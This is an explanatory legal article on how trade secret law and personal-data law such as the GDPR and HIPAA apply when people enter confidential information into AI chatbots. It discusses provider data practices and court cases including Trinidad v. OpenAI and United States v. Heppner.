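# Trade secrets and personal data in AI services: how the law and the safeguards differ

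## Personal data, trade secrets and what an AI service does with a prompt

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Claude (Anthropic) run on their providers' computers, so whatever a user types or uploads goes to an outside company. People use these services to shorten emails, tidy spreadsheets and explain contracts, and some of what they paste in is sensitive. Privacy laws limit what organisations can do with information about identifiable people. Trade secret law gives a business a claim against anyone who wrongly takes, uses or reveals information it profits from because competitors do not have it.

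Whether privacy law applies depends on whom the information is about, while trade secret law covers information that is valuable because its holder has kept it secret. A single document can fall under both, and someone who pastes it into a chatbot may not have considered either.

Suppose a pharmacist at a private hospital chain has a note containing a patient's full name, his latest kidney test results, and an unpublished formula developed by the chain's staff. The formula uses kidney results to calculate the dose of a drug that damaged kidneys clear too slowly. To check her arithmetic, she copies the whole note into a chatbot and asks what dose the patient should get. Her message gives the company that runs the chatbot both the patient's results, which are of no use to the chain's competitors, and the formula, whose secrecy doesn't matter to the patient.

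### Information about people

The name and the kidney results are personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data in its opening chapter, *General provisions*, as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a living human being, as opposed to a company. Information without a name also counts if an identification number, location data or a combination of physical, economic or social traits points to one individual. The information doesn't have to be intimate, so the delivery address on an online order is personal data too.

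The GDPR protects people when organisations process data about them, and it keeps that data moving between the member states, which may not block the flow on data protection grounds. Because it has both purposes, it mostly sets conditions on handling personal data, and these apply widely. "Processing" includes collecting, storing, retrieving, consulting, using, transmitting and erasing data, which covers almost everything an AI service does with a prompt. A company with no office in the EU must still comply when it offers goods or services, even free ones, to people there. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so it does not bind someone who asks a chatbot to improve a cousin's birthday speech. The pharmacist is at work and cannot rely on this exemption.

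An organization's responsibilities under the regulation depend on its role. The controller decides why and how to process the data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The hospital chain is the controller of its patient records. The chatbot's provider may be the chain's processor or a controller in its own right, depending largely on the kind of account the pharmacist used and the contract that covers it.

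The EU has been discussing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital law. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states want to keep the current definition. They have yet to agree on the final text with the European Parliament.

In the United States, the kidney results fall under a narrower law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Congress missed HIPAA's three-year deadline for passing health privacy legislation, so the job fell to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which issued the Privacy Rule in December 2000. HHS says a major goal of the rule is to protect people's health information while letting it flow where good care and public health require. The rule binds "covered entities", which are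 health insurers, clearinghouses that convert health data between formats, and hospitals, doctors and other care providers that send standard transactions such as insurance claims electronically. It also applies to their business associates, the outside firms that handle identifiable health information for them.

Protected health information (PHI) is identifiable information about a person's health, care or payment for care that one of these organisations holds or transmits, whether on a computer, on paper or in speech. An example is a dental insurer's record of the bill for a named customer's filling. Whether information is PHI depends on who holds it as well as what it contains. The kidney results are PHI in the hospital chain's files. If the patient typed the same numbers into a chatbot at home, they would not be PHI in the chatbot provider's records, because the provider would not be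 acting as a covered entity or on behalf of one. Under the GDPR, the numbers would be personal data in both places.

### Information that a business keeps secret

The formula identifies nobody, so neither the GDPR nor HIPAA covers it. Its protection, if it has any, comes from trade secret law, whose international basis is Article 39 of the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), a 1994 treaty that binds the members of the World Trade Organization. The article, which uses the term "undisclosed information" instead of "trade secret", requires members to let people and companies prevent others from acquiring, using or disclosing such information in ways "contrary to honest commercial practices". The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it. It must also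 have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. *Trade Secret Confidentiality Using Artificial Intelligence and AI Tools* (2025), a report by a committee of the International Trademark Association (INTA), notes that each country decides what counts as reasonable.

State law traditionally governed trade secrets in the United States. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) gave businesses a federal claim as well, which lets them sue in federal court for damages or for an order stopping the use of the secret. Congress added this claim to a criminal statute from 1996, so the definition of a trade secret appears among the federal crimes, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021). It covers financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information of all kinds, including formulas. The owner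 must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must have independent economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means.

In that last condition, "others" means people who could profit from the information. Until 2016 the comparison was with "the public". The change matters for specialised information such as a dosing formula, which hardly any member of the public would know. The question now is whether rival hospitals or drug companies know it.

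The DTSA also added a federal definition of misappropriation, the wrong for which a holder can sue. Broadly, it means acquiring a trade secret by improper means such as theft, bribery or deception, or disclosing or using one in breach of a duty to protect it. Reverse engineering and independent derivation are lawful under the U.S. Code. If pharmacists at another chain work out the same formula from published drug studies, they may use it freely.

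The EU legislated in the same year with *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). According to its recitals, some member states previously had no legal definition of a trade secret, and remedies differed from one country to the next. The legislators worried that firms would hold back from joint research or outsourcing across borders if their know-how lost protection abroad. The directive sets a common minimum, which each state writes into its own law and may exceed, so a hospital in Lyon would sue under French law. Its definition repeats the conditions of Article 39 almost word for word. The recitals exclude trivial information and the skills and experience that employees gain in the normal course of their jobs. The directive also makes exceptions for journalism and whistleblowing.

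A wholesaler's list of its customers and their discounts is a typical trade secret, provided the wholesaler takes steps to keep it secret. If the list names individual buyers, it is also personal data.

Confidential business information is a looser category, and none of the laws described here defines it. It covers anything a business wants to keep private, whether or not it would qualify as a trade secret. For example, the seating plan for an office move that staff have not yet heard about is confidential business information, though no competitor would pay for it. INTA treats trade secrets as the part of this category that has economic value because it is secret. A contract can oblige someone to keep the rest private, but outside the contract the holder has much less legal protection.

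Publication affects the two halves of the pharmacist's note differently. The patient's kidney results would still be his personal data if a newspaper printed them, but the chain would lose its trade secret if a medical journal printed the formula. According to the EU directive's recitals, a trade secret holder cannot return to the earlier position after public disclosure.

The hospital chain's position also differs for each half of the message. It owes the patient duties over the kidney results and may be held responsible for what its pharmacist did with them. The chain itself holds the right to the formula, so it will want to know whether her message weakened that right.

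### The path of the prompt

What the chatbot's provider does with the note matters to both questions. The note first goes to the provider's servers, which may be far from the hospital. OpenAI stores content from its consumer services on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. Besides the typed text, Google collects uploaded files, device and browser identifiers and the user's general location, according to the October 2026 version of its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. It also collects the service's answer and a record of the model's steps in reaching it. The recommended dose is therefore on the provider's systems too, along with the numbers used to produce it.

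Next, the service assembles the model's context, the text the model works from while it answers. This typically includes the provider's standing instructions, the earlier messages in the conversation, any documents the service has retrieved, and the note. Answering does not change the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, so at this point the model has not learned the formula in any lasting way.

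Many chatbots can still use the text later, because they now have memory features that carry details from one conversation into the same user's later ones. Gemini, for example, can draw on past chats to personalise its answers. A formula the pharmacist pastes on Monday may be part of the context on Friday, when they ask about something else.

The provider also keeps a record of the exchange. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, and users can change that to three months, 36 months or no limit. Google and OpenAI also offer temporary chats for more private use. Google keeps these for 72 hours, and OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

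People may read some of these records. OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors see user content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It limits access to those who need it and logs each instance. At Google, reviewers read some chats to judge the answers and suggest better ones. A user can stop this by turning off the "Keep activity" setting, but reviewers may still see chats for safety and security reasons. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects the pharmacist better than her patient, whose name is in the note. Both companies ask users not to enter sensitive or confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see.

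Training is a separate use of a prompt, and the rules depend on the account. Individual accounts come with standard consumer terms, while organisations usually buy the service on enterprise terms that put more duties on the provider. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train its models on conversations from individual accounts unless the user opts out, and by default does not train on what business customers send. If individuals who have opted out rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, the whole conversation may still be used for training. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data but describes no similar step for business secrets, and removing the patient's name would not remove the formula.

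A model may memorise a passage of its training text, storing it in its parameters closely enough to reproduce it later. Deleting the original chat does not remove the passage from a model that has already trained on it.

A provider may also keep some data after a user deletes a chat. OpenAI erases a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat (removed the details that link it to a person) and separated it from the account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Anthropic also clears deleted conversations from its back-end storage within 30 days, but if a user has allowed it to train on their chats, it may keep de-identified data in its training systems for up to five years. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

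If the pharmacist used a personal ChatGPT account and realises her mistake the next morning, she can delete the chat. She can also opt out of having her conversations used for training, but the opt-out applies only to new ones.

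## How each kind of information gains and loses legal protection

In the pharmacist's example, the GDPR protects the patient's kidney results without any action on his part. The hospital chain, however, has to act to gain legal protection for its dosing formula, and it can lose that protection through its own carelessness or someone else's research.

### The elements of a trade secret

The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western United States, splits the US definition into three elements: actual secrecy, reasonable measures to protect it, and economic value that comes from it. Sprankling's *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* explains that most state courts apply nearly the same test because almost every state has adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act (UTSA), the model law on which Congress based the DTSA.

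The first element fails if competitors could "readily ascertain" the information, a phrase that neither statute defines. The official comment on the UTSA lists trade journals and reference books as sources of readily ascertainable information, and most courts look at how much time, effort and expense a defendant would need to get or reproduce the information. Posting information on the internet doesn't always end its secrecy. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, a California appeals court noted that a posting could be so obscure or short-lived that the people who would profit from the information never learn of it. Under a Nevada statute, information that appears online still counts as secret if the owner gets it taken down within a reasonable time.

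The EU directive applies its "readily accessible" test to information "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". A paint maker can therefore have a trade secret in a mixture even if every rival stocks the same pigments, as long as the rivals don't know the proportions. The U.S. Code allows the same result because it lists compilations among the things that can be trade secrets.

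Economic value is the easiest element to prove. The Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition, a summary of case law that American courts often cite, requires only an advantage over others that is more than trivial. But the value must come from secrecy. A hotel's evacuation plan is useful to the hotel, but other hotels would gain nothing by reading it. Both the US and the EU count potential as well as actual value, so information about a product that never reached the market can qualify.

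The third element, reasonable measures, is the one that requires continuing work. Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, notes that the law requires only some precautions, which need not be completely effective. Under the UTSA comment, owners need not adopt "extreme and unduly expensive procedures". Courts weigh the value of the secret against the cost of protecting it and consider how foreseeable the leak was. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, persuasive evidence includes confidentiality agreements, need-to-know access, staff training, labels on documents and a duty to return materials.

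Courts disagree about why trade secret law requires precautions to keep information secret. Some treat the precautions as evidence that the information was valuable enough to justify a lawsuit, and others as evidence that the defendant probably obtained it by improper means. Under the EU Trade Secrets Directive, the duty to take precautions may fall on a licensee rather than the company that developed the information.

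### Disclosure to someone with no duty of confidence

A manufacturer has to share its secrets with staff, suppliers and advisers, and the secrets stay protected as long as each of these people owes it a duty of confidence. The duty can come from a contract or from the circumstances. Samuelson (2000), in *Privacy As Intellectual Property?*, gives the example of a consultant who studies a firm's operations to advise it. Both sides understand that he may not sell what he learns, even if nobody wrote that down.

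A trade secret loses its protection when its owner tells it to someone who has no duty to keep it confidential. American courts usually trace this rule to *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To register its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data that had cost it more than $23.6 million to produce. A 1978 law let the agency publish much of this data and use it when considering competitors' applications. Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires.

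The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that because a trade secret is intangible, a company's property right in it extends only as far as the company protects it from disclosure. The company loses that right if it makes the secret public or tells people who are "under no obligation to protect the confidentiality of the information."

Whether the government owed Monsanto anything then depended on what it had promised when the company submitted each batch of data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the pesticide statute guaranteed confidentiality for data companies marked as trade secrets, and the Court held that disclosing those data could be a taking. Before that period the statute did not address disclosure, and afterwards it expressly allowed it. A general law that punished officials for unauthorised leaks did not amount to a promise of confidentiality. The Court also thought it irrelevant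 that Monsanto could still use published data to develop products, because a trade secret's value lies in preventing others from using it.

The Court was interpreting the Constitution and Missouri law, 32 years before Congress passed the DTSA, but judges have since applied the rule to the DTSA too, including in *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, a 2026 case about a ChatGPT user. A duty of confidence can also expire. In *Analog Technologies v. Analog Devices* (2024), which Chambers describes, the federal appeals court in Boston rejected a trade secret claim because the agreement between the companies no longer limited what the defendant could do with the information.

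### Personal data after a leak

The GDPR requires organisations that hold personal data to secure it. A clinic that leaves its patient files on a train breaks the regulation, which also binds any organisation that picks up the files.

Personal data loses GDPR protection when the person it describes dies, though member states may make their own rules for data about the dead. It also loses protection if it is made anonymous, meaning that nobody could link it to a person by any method they are reasonably likely to use.

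Sensitive personal data can lose some of its legal protection when the person it describes makes it public. The GDPR forbids organisations from processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless an exception applies, and one exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". A politician who tells a television interviewer about her diabetes has probably done this. An organisation can then use the fact without relying on another exception, such as her explicit consent. It still needs an ordinary legal basis, and she can still ask for a copy of the data it holds about her.

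In a 2024 case that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta, the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowly interpreted the exception for data that people have made public themselves. Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The court held that this did not allow Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation, collected elsewhere, to target advertising at him. A leak by a third party doesn't trigger the exception.

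Some American laws give publication more weight. California's consumer privacy act, for example, leaves publicly available information out of its definition of personal information.

HIPAA's coverage depends on who holds the information, so it would not usually cover test results that a patient typed into a chatbot himself. If hackers steal a hospital's files, the Privacy Rule still binds the hospital but not a website that republishes them. A patient's decision to discuss his condition with a reporter does not permit the hospital to do so.

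Whether HIPAA protects health information also depends on the role in which an organization holds it. When a hospital treats one of its own nurses, HIPAA covers the treatment record but not a sick note in her personnel file, which is an employment record. HIPAA protects a person's health information for 50 years after death, while the GDPR does not cover the data of the dead.

### Patents, copyright and secrets

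American lawyers usually class trade secrets as intellectual property, along with patents and copyrights. A trade secret gives its holder much less power over outsiders than a patent does, and its protection ends differently from that of a patent or copyright.

| | Trade secret | Patent | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Valuable information of almost any kind | Inventions | The wording or other expression of a work |
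| Starts | When the information meets the legal test | When a patent office grants it | When the author records the work |
| Lasts | As long as the information stays secret | Usually 20 years from filing | Usually the author's life plus 70 years |
| Publication | Ends protection | Normally happens 18 months after filing | Has no effect |
| Someone who gets there independently | May use the information | Infringes | Does not infringe |

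Copyright in a text doesn't make its contents secret. The publisher of a pharmacology textbook holds the copyright in its wording, but any reader may use the dosing methods it explains. Trade secret law can protect information that copyright doesn't. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, points out in Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) that a trade secret need not be original. A table of test results too routine for copyright could still qualify. A trade secret also doesn't need a human creator, whereas US law does not grant patents for inventions that an AI system made alone.

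Reverse engineering is lawful and can give a competitor a trade secret of its own. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) quotes the UTSA comment on this point, which applies when the reverse engineering was "lengthy and expensive". Both companies may then use the information or license it. According to Sprankling, each may also disclose it without the other's consent, and if either publishes it, both lose their trade secret.

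### Property or a duty of confidence

English courts first awarded damages for the misuse of trade secrets in 1817 and American courts in 1837, and lawyers have argued since about what the courts were protecting. Lemley recounts that nineteenth-century judges sometimes called secrets property. By the early twentieth century, misappropriation was usually seen as a wrong based on a breach of confidence or other bad conduct, and the 1939 Restatement of Torts firmly denied that secrets were property. *Monsanto* moved back towards the property view by holding that the Fifth Amendment protects a trade secret that state law recognises.

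Samuelson thinks the older view describes the law better. A patent holder has rights against everybody, whereas the holder of a secret can act only against people who broke an agreement, betrayed a confidence or used improper means, such as searching a rival's rubbish. Lemley accepts that trade secrets are not property in the ordinary sense but would treat them as intellectual property because legal protection leads companies to disclose more. Companies that could not sue would spend heavily on locks and share their knowledge with very few people. Only things a company could have hidden need this protection. The inventor of the paper clip reveals it by selling it, so he or she should apply for a patent. Lemley also argues that judges who concentrate on the defendant's bad behaviour tend to forget to check whether there was any secret.

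The view that trade secrets are property has had less success outside the United States. *Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024) describes how American negotiators tried and failed to have the TRIPS agreement recognise trade secrets as property. Article 39 instead protects "undisclosed information" under the rules against unfair competition. Continental legal systems also limit property rights to a closed list, which private parties cannot extend by contract, and the EU directive gives the holder of a trade secret no exclusive right.

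Whether a trade secret is treated as property or as a matter of confidence, entering it into a chatbot mostly raises the same question, which is whether the provider owed a duty of confidence. Without that duty, disclosure destroys the property right and the provider has nothing to breach.

### Owning facts about oneself

In the late 1990s several American writers proposed giving individuals the kind of property right that trade secret holders were claiming. Kenneth Laudon, for example, suggested a National Information Market. People would deposit their personal data with local banks, which would sell "baskets" of data to companies, and the depositors would share the proceeds.

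Samuelson saw the appeal of making companies pay for personal data, but doubted that a property right would protect privacy. A company that bought the data outright could resell them to anyone, just as the buyer of a car can resell the car. Someone happy for a bookshop to know what she reads might not want her insurer to know. Intellectual property also exists to encourage people to create things, but most personal data already exist.

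She proposed borrowing the default rules for licensing trade secrets instead. Under those rules, a company that receives a secret for one purpose may not use it for another without permission. It generally may not pass the secret on, and it can lose its licence if it breaks an important term. Third parties are also bound if they know the information reached them through a breach of confidence. Applied to personal data, these rules would give people control without anyone owning the facts, and people who wanted to trade their data could agree to different terms.

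Her scheme depends on somebody setting the terms, however, and she acknowledged that website visitors rarely do. She proposed treating the site's own privacy policy as a promise, which would bind companies to their policies but still let them decide what those policies say.

Litman's *Information Privacy/Information Property* (2000) went further in opposing the treatment of personal data as property. She argued that the main reason to call something property is to make it easy to sell. A shopper who signed up for a supermarket discount card would sign away the record of her purchases in the small print, giving the supermarket a stronger claim to it than before. Some reformers hoped that browser software would negotiate on people's behalf. Litman replied that customers could already state their preferences cheaply, and that the main expense for a bank or shop was honouring them. She also objected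 that owning facts would restrict what other people may say. She preferred to develop the law on breach of confidence, but expected it to offer only modest protection because courts create new claims slowly and legislatures can override them.

Solove, in *Privacy as Property?*, adds that people cannot price their data sensibly because they don't know what a company will later combine it with. Many facts also involve more than one person, such as Jack's sale of a copy of *War and Peace* to Jill. And a company can train a model on other people's data and use it to infer things about someone who never sold any. His most practical objection is that people cannot bargain away their current rights under privacy statutes, such as deletion or withdrawing consent, while the owner of property can usually sell all of it.

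Samuelson wanted to borrow the rule that information given for one purpose may be used only for that purpose. European data protection law already included this rule when she wrote. The GDPR keeps a version that binds companies whether or not anyone negotiated, which avoids the weakness in her scheme.

### Whether AI makes secrets "readily ascertainable"

A capable model can combine information from thousands of documents, and some lawyers think this will end legal protection for many secrets that their holders have never disclosed. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026), the trade secrets lawyer John F. Marsh said that customer lists were "on borrowed time" as trade secrets.

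Sprankling gives the fullest argument that AI could end trade secret protection for some information. Courts have judged whether information is readily ascertainable, and so unprotected, by what a person could reasonably find. The Restatement therefore protects a secret even if someone could in theory piece it together from scattered published references, because nobody would take the trouble. An AI system can do it in minutes, so Sprankling expects courts to start judging by what AI could find. His example is *Fireworks Spectacular v. Premier Pyrotechnics*, where a court protected a list of potential fireworks buyers partly because compiling it had taken hundreds of hours of cold calls. If a rival could now get the same list from a chatbot, the list would no longer qualify. A company that used AI to produce its secret might also have to show that no public system would give a similar answer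 to a similar prompt.

Sprankling also suggests that an advanced system might work out the Coca-Cola formula from the published ingredients and existing research on cola flavours. The best evidence so far points to reverse engineering as the threat instead. According to Chambers, a YouTuber announced a "chemically identical" recipe early in 2026, after a year of work with borrowed laboratory equipment. Courts usually decide whether a secret is readily ascertainable by the time and expense needed to uncover it, and a secret that takes a year in a laboratory to uncover does not meet that test. Software looks more exposed because AI has made it much easier to reverse engineer, according to Mondaq's *Trade Secrets 2025 in Review*.

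The effect is probably smaller than Marsh expects, because a model can reconstruct a secret from public material only if the material determines the answer. A furniture maker's catalogue and shipping records might reveal who supplies its timber, but not the discount it negotiated last week. If the model produces a plausible guess, the rival still has to check it, which may cost as much as doing the research.

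The definition also requires that the means be proper. In 1970 a federal appeals court held that photographing a half-built DuPont chemical plant from an aeroplane could be improper, even though the photographers had broken no other law. Israel Desks' *December Edition 2025* (2025), a magazine for lawyers, cites a case in which a court recognised that using a bot to collect more data than a person could feasibly collect might also be improper. But the law on scraping is not settled in holders' favour. According to Marsh, a federal appeals court said in 2024 that scraping may be "perfectly legitimate" in some cases. Jurors may be less tolerant, as Hrdy and two co-authors found that people deciding a case were more likely to see misappropriation if the defendant had used AI.

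As of April 2026, no reported decision had directly settled whether a secret that AI can uncover is readily ascertainable, according to IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026). The article said courts would probably treat AI like any other way of searching public sources. It suggested this might be acceptable, since information that anyone can easily work out arguably never deserved protection. Sarah Tishler, a trade secrets lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that commentators in the 1990s had feared the internet would destroy trade secrets, but it had only raised the bar for protecting them.

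The answer in a given case will probably depend on the tools used. Avery Williams, a litigator, said it would be hard to call information secret if a man at home could obtain it with an ordinary chatbot, and contrasted him with a team of scientists using a model they had adapted for the task. Sprankling notes that even where the argument against secrecy is sound, a trade secret keeps its protection in practice until someone wins that argument in court.

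AI may also raise the standard for reasonable measures. Sprankling advises companies to encrypt more strongly, restrict staff use of public AI tools and keep some information off computers. If courts come to expect these measures, companies will have to pay for many of the safeguards that, on Lemley's theory, trade secret law was meant to save them from buying.

### Both tests on one note

The GDPR's stricter protection for health data still applies to the kidney results, because the patient has not made them public himself. If the pharmacist works for a chain in the United States and used a personal account, HIPAA probably does not cover the copy in the chat, because the AI provider was serving her and not the chain.

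Whether the formula qualifies as a trade secret depends largely on where it came from. If the chain's staff fitted it to a handful of published drug studies, a rival with a good model might get the same equation in an afternoon, and a court could find it readily ascertainable even if the pharmacist had never used a chatbot. If they derived it from years of the chain's own treatment records, it probably isn't readily ascertainable, because outsiders lack the data. Its value should be easy to show, since other hospitals would pay to avoid dosing errors. The chain would also need evidence that it treated the formula as secret, such as limits on who could open the file. Merely not publishing it would not be enough.

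The chain would then face the *Monsanto* rule, under which an owner loses a secret by giving it to someone with no duty to keep it. Whether the chatbot's provider had such a duty depends largely on the terms of the account. However, the rule describes an owner who discloses a secret, and the chain never decided to send its formula to anyone.

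## Whether entering a trade secret into a chatbot ends its protection

Few courts have ruled on trade secrets that someone typed into a chatbot. According to IPWatchdog, *Trinidad v. OpenAI* was the first decision to address the issue directly. It concerned a woman who entered her own ideas, which is a simpler case than a pharmacist entering her employer's formula.

### Trinidad v. OpenAI

In July 2025 Rebecca Trinidad sued OpenAI without a lawyer, claiming copyright infringement and misappropriation of trade secrets under the DTSA, among other things. She said she had worked with ChatGPT to develop several "frameworks" for AI systems, including a way for several AI agents to work together, and that OpenAI then took and sold them. She also said she had got ChatGPT to remember things from one conversation to the next.

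On 5 January 2026, Judge Jon Tigar of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the whole case in his *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*. At this stage of an American lawsuit, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim. Tigar found that the facts she alleged would not. She had not alleged any measures to keep the frameworks secret. She had said that she developed them with ChatGPT, and he accepted OpenAI's argument that she must therefore have shared them with the company. He held that she had lost any right to them under the *Monsanto* rule, because OpenAI had no duty to keep them confidential.

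Trinidad argued that OpenAI's terms of use made her the owner of whatever ChatGPT wrote for her. Tigar replied that a trade secret claim requires secrecy, so ownership did not matter once she had disclosed the ideas. Trinidad also argued that her consent to the terms should not count because they were an unfair contract that users could not negotiate. Tigar held that the only question under the DTSA was whether she took reasonable measures to keep the frameworks secret. By accepting the terms, she had agreed to disclose them, whether or not a court would enforce the agreement.

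His answer on unfairness is hard to fault. If a court struck out the terms, OpenAI might lose its permission to use what Trinidad typed, but that would not create a promise of confidentiality. He said much less about why OpenAI owed her no duty of confidence. He did not examine what the terms or the privacy policy promised, or ask whether she had turned off training. But she had to show that she had protected the frameworks, and she had given him nothing to support that.

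The decision is a weak precedent because a district court's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same court, and no lawyer argued Trinidad's side. She cited her own online publications as proof of ownership, so some of her material may already have been public. Tigar called it "highly improbable" that she had greatly improved ChatGPT by using it, and noted that courts had dismissed her similar suits against other AI companies as frivolous. He did not let her amend the complaint.

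She also used a consumer account, so the ruling does not cover a company whose contract obliges the provider to keep its data confidential. But *Monsanto* is a Supreme Court decision, so even a better-prepared plaintiff with a consumer account would have to show that the provider owed a duty of confidence.

### Two rulings about evidence

Commentaries on *Trinidad* often pair it with *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal case about attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice out of evidence. Prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself, though his lawyers had not asked him to. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents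 recording these exchanges, and his lawyers claimed that the privilege covered them.

Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against Heppner on 10 February 2026 and gave his reasons a week later. Rakoff's *Memorandum* (2026) first notes that Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim of attorney-client privilege. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, and trade secret lawyers cite this second finding.

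Rakoff based his conclusion on more than Heppner's use of another company's service. Under the version of Anthropic's privacy policy he consulted, the company collected users' inputs and Claude's answers and used them for training. It could also disclose them to third parties, including government regulators, even without a subpoena. Heppner therefore had no "reasonable expectation of confidentiality". Rakoff added that if any of the information was privileged and came from Heppner's lawyers, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

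On the same day, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan took a more relaxed view of chatbots. Sohyon Warner was representing herself in a discrimination suit against her former employer, the fuel-pump maker Gilbarco, which demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti refused the demand in his *Order Denying Plaintiff's Motion for Sanctions* (2026), partly because Gilbarco had asked too late. He also held that the work-product doctrine, which shields material prepared for a lawsuit from the other side, protected what she had done with ChatGPT.

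Gilbarco argued that Warner had given up work-product protection by using ChatGPT. Patti answered that a litigant loses the protection only by disclosing material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. He wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background. He agreed with Warner that Gilbarco's theory would remove the protection from material written in nearly any modern drafting software.

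Patti had been stricter about other people's documents. In October 2025 he amended the protective order in Warner's case to bar the parties from uploading anything marked confidential to any AI platform. Gilbarco had hesitated to hand over some personnel records because it feared Warner would upload them. Berman (2025), a lawyer, commented in *Order Prohibiting Upload of Confidential Discovery Documents to Artificial Intelligence ("AI")* that the ban was probably justified on the facts but too broad as a general rule, since legal services such as Westlaw and Lexis protect the documents users upload.

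### Three rules about disclosure

*Heppner* and *Warner* do not settle the trade secret question, because each kind of protection ends in a different way. Courts read attorney-client privilege narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence from them, and disclosure to an outsider usually ends it. Work-product protection exists to stop one side from reading the other's preparation, so disclosure to an outsider rarely ends it unless the opponent is likely to learn of the material. For a trade secret, the effect of disclosure depends on whether the outsider owes a duty of confidence.

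Suppose a brewery owner has a letter from her lawyer, her own notes for a lawsuit against a landlord, and an unpublished recipe. The table shows what happens if she discloses each of them to someone else.

| | Lawyer's letter (privilege) | Notes for the lawsuit (work product) | Recipe (trade secret) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier who signed a confidentiality agreement | Usually loses protection | Usually keeps it | Keeps it |
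| A neighbour who promised nothing | Usually loses protection | Usually keeps it | Can lose it |
| The landlord | Loses protection | Loses it | Can lose it, unless the landlord owes a duty of confidence |

Rakoff's ruling could mislead a company that uses a chatbot under a contract with confidentiality terms, because sharing a document with an outsider can end privilege without ending trade secrecy. His reading of the privacy policy is more useful. A provider that is allowed to train on a customer's text and pass it to others has hardly promised to keep it confidential. For consumer accounts, this fills part of the gap that Tigar left.

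Patti's reasoning does little to help a trade secret holder. It didn't matter to him whether OpenAI had promised Warner confidentiality, because OpenAI was not her opponent, but under *Monsanto* that promise is the main issue. The phrase "tools, not persons" also does not account for the fact that a chatbot provider, unlike the maker of a filing cabinet, can keep a copy of what a customer enters.

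The two judges also disagreed about work product, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Rakoff would protect only material prepared by a lawyer or at a lawyer's request, while Patti held that a litigant without a lawyer can claim the protection for her own work. *Heppner and Gilbarco*, a comparison of the cases by the law firm Perkins Coie, points out that Heppner's reports would have failed Rakoff's test even if he had written them by hand.

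### Employees who paste without permission

Trinidad and Heppner chose to share their own information. But in a workplace, the person typing is usually an employee, and the secret belongs to the employer, who may not know it was shared. S&P Global (2026) reported in February that companies were increasingly unsure whether information remains a trade secret after staff enter it into AI systems.

*West Technology Group v. Sundstrom* is the case lawyers cite most often on this point, though it never resolved the question. Two technology companies dismissed a salesman, Karl Sundstrom, on 1 February 2024. Four days later, Otter, an AI service that records and transcribes meetings, tried to join a sales call under his name, according to National Law Review's *Mind Your Audience* (2024). The companies alleged that he had used Otter without authorisation to record confidential meetings and could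 still access the recordings. Law360 (2024) reported that they also accused him of forwarding more than 200 confidential messages to his personal email address and taking trade secrets for accounts worth $12 million.

The companies sued him under the DTSA and for breach of contract. Their trade secret claim depended on the information still being secret after Otter had recorded it. On 21 February 2024 Law360 reported that a federal judge had ordered Sundstrom to return any internal documents and swear that he had no more. The parties settled that November and jointly asked for a permanent injunction, according to Law360's *West Technology Group, LLC et al v. Sundstrom* (2024). No court decided whether the copies on Otter's systems had affected the companies' rights.

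Employers' best argument comes from the wording of the DTSA, which requires "the owner" to have taken reasonable measures. A company that limited access to a formula and bound its staff to confidentiality has done so, even if one of them broke the rules. If every unauthorised disclosure ended protection, a company would lose its secret through the act it wanted to sue over. Article 39 of TRIPS and the EU directive similarly refer to the steps taken by whoever lawfully controls the information.

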